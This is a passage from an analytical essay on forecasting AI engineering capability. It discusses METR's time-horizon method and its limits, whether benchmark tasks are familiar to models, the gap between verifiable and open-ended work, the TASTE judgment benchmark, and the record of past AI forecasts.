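The 99% in the example above is also least plausible for the copies agents are most likely to write. Huang and colleagues expect agents to produce mainly type 4 clones, which a text search for the faulty line won't find. An agent could compare functions by meaning, but it would first have to suspect that another version exists.

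Agents also use more tokens to read longer programs. Software Improvement Group's *State of Software 2026* (2026) reports that agents can use up to 1,000 times as many tokens on a task as an ordinary chat about code. The company, whose business is assessing software quality, also estimates that cleaning up badly structured code can save €870,000 of developer time per system per year. That figure covers all maintenance problems, not just duplication. None of these studies timed agents on the same maintenance work with and without the duplicates, so it is unclear how much duplication still slows maintenance when agents do the work.

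## What does it imply for forecasts of AI doing new engineering work?

Productivity studies measure what AI does for developers now. Forecasters also want to know when AI will be able to do engineering work that it can't do yet, which they usually estimate by extending a trend in test results. Ordinary benchmark scores are hard to extend because they stop at 100%. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* adds that nobody can forecast the scores of much later models because no existing benchmark is hard enough to challenge them.

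METR, which ran the developer trials described in the previous section, avoids this problem because it rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which produced the forecast *AI 2027*, considers this the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

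### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × (log *h* − log *t*)

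Here *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right side is zero and *p* is 50%. The 80% horizon on the same curve is *h* / 4^(1/*β*). For a model with a 50% horizon of four hours, the 80% horizon is one hour if *β* is 1 and 15 minutes if *β* is 0.5.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works on it. It also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance at every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

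METR times skilled people who are as new to the task as a freshly hired contractor. Someone who works on the code every day would be faster, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to less than two hours of that person's work.

### The latest estimates

In March 2025 METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. The difference matters a lot for forecasts, because the time horizon grows a little over threefold a year if it doubles every seven months and eightfold if it doubles every four.

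Recent models have improved faster than cautious forecasts predicted. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits its author's forecast that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, which was already above the long-run trend. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, only two and a half months after its predecessor's release. The author doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they take humans instead of measuring it. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

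*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

The human-time scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Two-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, but difficulty rose steadily beyond that. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no benchmark has a scale on which every step represents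 the same improvement. If he is right, a straight line on METR's chart depends on the choice of measure as well as on the models.

### Are METR's tasks familiar?

METR takes its tasks from two collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and from a set of shorter software problems. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR keeps some tasks private and, when testing open models on them, uses only hosting companies that store no data. Solutions to these private tasks are therefore less likely to be in the training data than solutions to SWE-bench tasks, which have always been public.

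METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions, and can be marked by a program. Developers train agents on large numbers of tasks like this, so METR's may resemble the fresh tasks in SWE-rebench, which have new solutions but a well-practised format. Nobody seems to have published a search of an open model's training data for near copies of METR's tasks, so we can only guess how familiar they are to models.

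### The case for a discount

If METR's tasks are mostly familiar, the trend shows how quickly AI is improving at familiar work. A forecast from that trend of when AI will complete a month-long engineering project then applies to unfamiliar projects only if the length of unfamiliar tasks AI can complete grows at the same pace.

The table uses invented numbers to show how much this matters. It counts a working month as 160 hours.

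| | Familiar work | Unfamiliar work, same growth | Unfamiliar work, slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon today | 16 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Doubling time | 4 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| Time until the horizon is 160 hours | 13 months | 21 months | 64 months |

A lower starting point delays the milestone by eight months, while slower growth delays it by more than four years. The argument for a large discount therefore depends on models improving more slowly at unfamiliar work, and evidence that they are currently worse at it is not enough.

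For a lower starting point alone, the delay is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between the two horizons:

delay = doubling time × log₂(familiar horizon / unfamiliar horizon)

We can roughly estimate how much unfamiliarity shortens the horizon by comparing SWE-bench Pro's public and private tasks. METR's curve uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Across the six models with comparable scores, the odds of success were about a third lower on the private tasks. If private tasks take people as long as public ones and the whole drop comes from unfamiliarity, then with *β* between 0.5 and 1, the horizon for unfamiliar work would be 44% to 66% of the horizon for familiar work. At the doubling times above, that is a delay of two to eight months. The true effect could be larger, because the private code still uses public libraries and the tasks still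 come with clear tests.

### Two replies

One reply is that the trend tracks familiar work but is still important. Almost every line of a typical program has a close match elsewhere, and most commercial software described as new combines existing parts. An AI that could reliably do the familiar share of engineering would change the profession even if it never improved at the rest.

How well this reply works depends on what the forecast predicts. AI that could do only familiar work would probably be enough to make software much cheaper or lead companies to hire fewer programmers. Forecasts in which AI takes over all of AI research require more. If familiar work filled 60% of researchers' time and AI did it instantly, research would go at most 2.5 times as fast, by the speed-up formula in the previous section. The duplication studies also found far fewer matches for five-line passages than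 for single lines, so they are much stronger evidence that the parts of a program are familiar than that their arrangement is.

The other reply is that the gap closes as models improve. A larger model trained on more varied code has seen something closer to any given task, and it may also learn general skills, such as tracing an error back to its cause, that work on unfamiliar code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's tests of 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code held out of training. The tests measured log-perplexity, the average surprise per token, which Hindle and colleagues also used in their study of Java and English. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

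This is good evidence that newer models predict a company's private code much better. It doesn't show that the gap has closed, because the models may have improved just as much on public code. If OpenAI also trains models on other parts of its code, the training data may contain near copies of code in the sample, as Allamanis found in other collections. Engineering also involves more than predicting the next token.

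SWE-bench Pro's private tasks don't show the gap closing. Scores dropped from public to private tasks by an average of about 7 points for the two models tested in 2025 and about 10 points for the four newer ones. Measured in odds, the drop was the same for both groups. That fits a constant delay better than a closing or widening gap, but six models with different budgets can't establish a trend.

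### Unfamiliar, long and hard to verify

A task can be unfamiliar, long or hard to verify without being the other two, though people on both sides often treat these as the same thing. A short program in a language invented last month is unfamiliar, but a few tests can check it in seconds. Rebuilding a well-known toolkit can take a person weeks, although every part of it is familiar and the result can be checked completely against the original. Choosing between two standard database designs for a booking system is familiar work and may take an hour, but nobody will know for a year whether the choice was good.

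Task length, unfamiliarity and difficulty of verification each make a different forecast go wrong. METR's trend already tracks task length. Unfamiliar tasks test whether skills transfer beyond the training data. Hard-to-verify tasks are a problem for training, because developers improve agents by rewarding successful attempts, and this works best when a program can check which attempts succeeded. A task with no automatic check can therefore be hard for AI even if the training data contain thousands of similar examples.

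### Progress on well-specified tasks

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for fast progress. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

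Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. One explanation METR offers is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case older comparisons with competitors would have understated the ability of Anthropic's models.

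METR's finding concerns tasks that are easy to verify. It doesn't separate familiar tasks from unfamiliar ones, so a benchmark index could rise twice as fast even if progress on unfamiliar work had not changed. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If that is right, agents are already contributing a lot to work on Anthropic's private code, perhaps by taking over the routine parts, which would fit the first reply. Outsiders can't check how agents contribute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

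### Work inside AI companies

OpenAI's data on its own researchers look much less impressive than the trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared them with 80% time horizons he inferred from benchmark scores. For the same models, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the inferred horizon was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's was about 12 minutes. The 26.7 hours comes from converting a general index into a time horizon, not from a METR measurement, so errors in the conversion add to the gap.

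Yet OpenAI's agents also complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). If both figures count success in the same way, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about two hours and a *β* of about 0.6. Success would then fall slowly as tasks get longer, and an agent that fails a fifth of 12-minute tasks must often be failing for reasons other than length, perhaps because the request is unclear or the task is impossible. A few such failures can greatly shorten the 80% horizon, so the ratio of 133 reflects reliability more than the length of task agents can handle.

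Success also depended on the kind of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. Both kinds of work are internal to OpenAI, so private code can't explain the difference.

OpenAI's more optimistic claims are compatible with these numbers. In September the company announced that it had an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. But eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People still choose the research priorities and judge the results.

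### Judging open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their tests, frontier agents conducted research and wrote papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. They plan to repeat the test with newer models. A single round can show that the gap exists but not that it is growing.

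METR reported a similar weakness in its November update. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*TASTE* (August 2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, isolates judgment better than these tests do. The model sees 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and has to pick the one in each pair that experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would score between about 40% and 60%, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, as reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and one below it.

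Models' judgment on TASTE did not improve as the models got better in general. Reading two proposals takes little time, so the task's length can't explain the failure. The cause is more likely that the right answer is hard to check than that the subject is unfamiliar, since models have probably read a great deal of safety research. But experts also disagree with each other nearly a quarter of the time, and a few disputed labels could lower every model's score.

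The table sets this evidence beside results from earlier sections. None of the studies measured familiarity directly, so that column is a judgment.

| Work | Unfamiliar? | Long? | Hard to verify? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New algorithms for the Fourier transform | Yes | Unclear | No | Success |
| Rebuilding gotree | Partly | Yes | No | 2,000 of 2,001 tests passed |
| SWE-bench Pro's private tasks | Probably | Somewhat | No | Lower scores than on public tasks |
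| Choosing between research proposals (TASTE) | Probably not | No | Yes | Near chance |
| Writing research papers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Experts rejected them |

AI has failed most clearly at work that is hard to verify, including the shortest task in the table. It has done better on unfamiliar work with a reliable check. This suggests that AI may be able to do a project with exact requirements and good tests by the time forecasts predict, even if nothing like it exists, but may take longer than predicted to manage a routine project with vague goals.

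### The record of past forecasts

The record of earlier forecasts is a reason to be cautious about discounting the trend. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and the public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

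Todd had been more bullish than most, but he predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was already $100 billion in July.

FrontierMath is another test with checkable answers, so it's weak evidence about open-ended work. Revenue is better evidence, because customers pay for help with their own problems, many of which no benchmark covers. But they may be paying mainly for help with familiar problems. Todd's results show that the case for caution misled people about things that were easy to count. Nobody has kept a comparable score for forecasts about unfamiliar engineering, so we don't know whether those were too high or too low.

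### Which results would favour each side?

The most useful test would give successive models two sets of engineering tasks, one with close matches in the training data and one without. Both sets would need clear tests and similar human completion times. If the time horizon on the unfamiliar set doubled more slowly, the discount argument would be right and long-range forecasts should move back by years. If it doubled at the same pace, forecasts should move back by months at most. A narrowing gap between the two time horizons would support the reply that scale solves the problem.

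OpenAI could provide weaker evidence by publishing its models' loss on new public code and on its own private code. It probably already has this data. If loss fell faster on the private code, that would favour the second reply. If it fell equally on both, models would be improving without closing the gap.

Better scores on TASTE would matter a great deal for forecasts of automated research, though they would not favour either side in the dispute about familiarity. If models matched the experts 77% of the time but still did worse on unfamiliar code, developers would have solved the judgment problem first. If models instead came to handle unfamiliar code easily while their TASTE scores stayed near chance, agents could build almost anything specified precisely, but people would still have to decide what was worth building.
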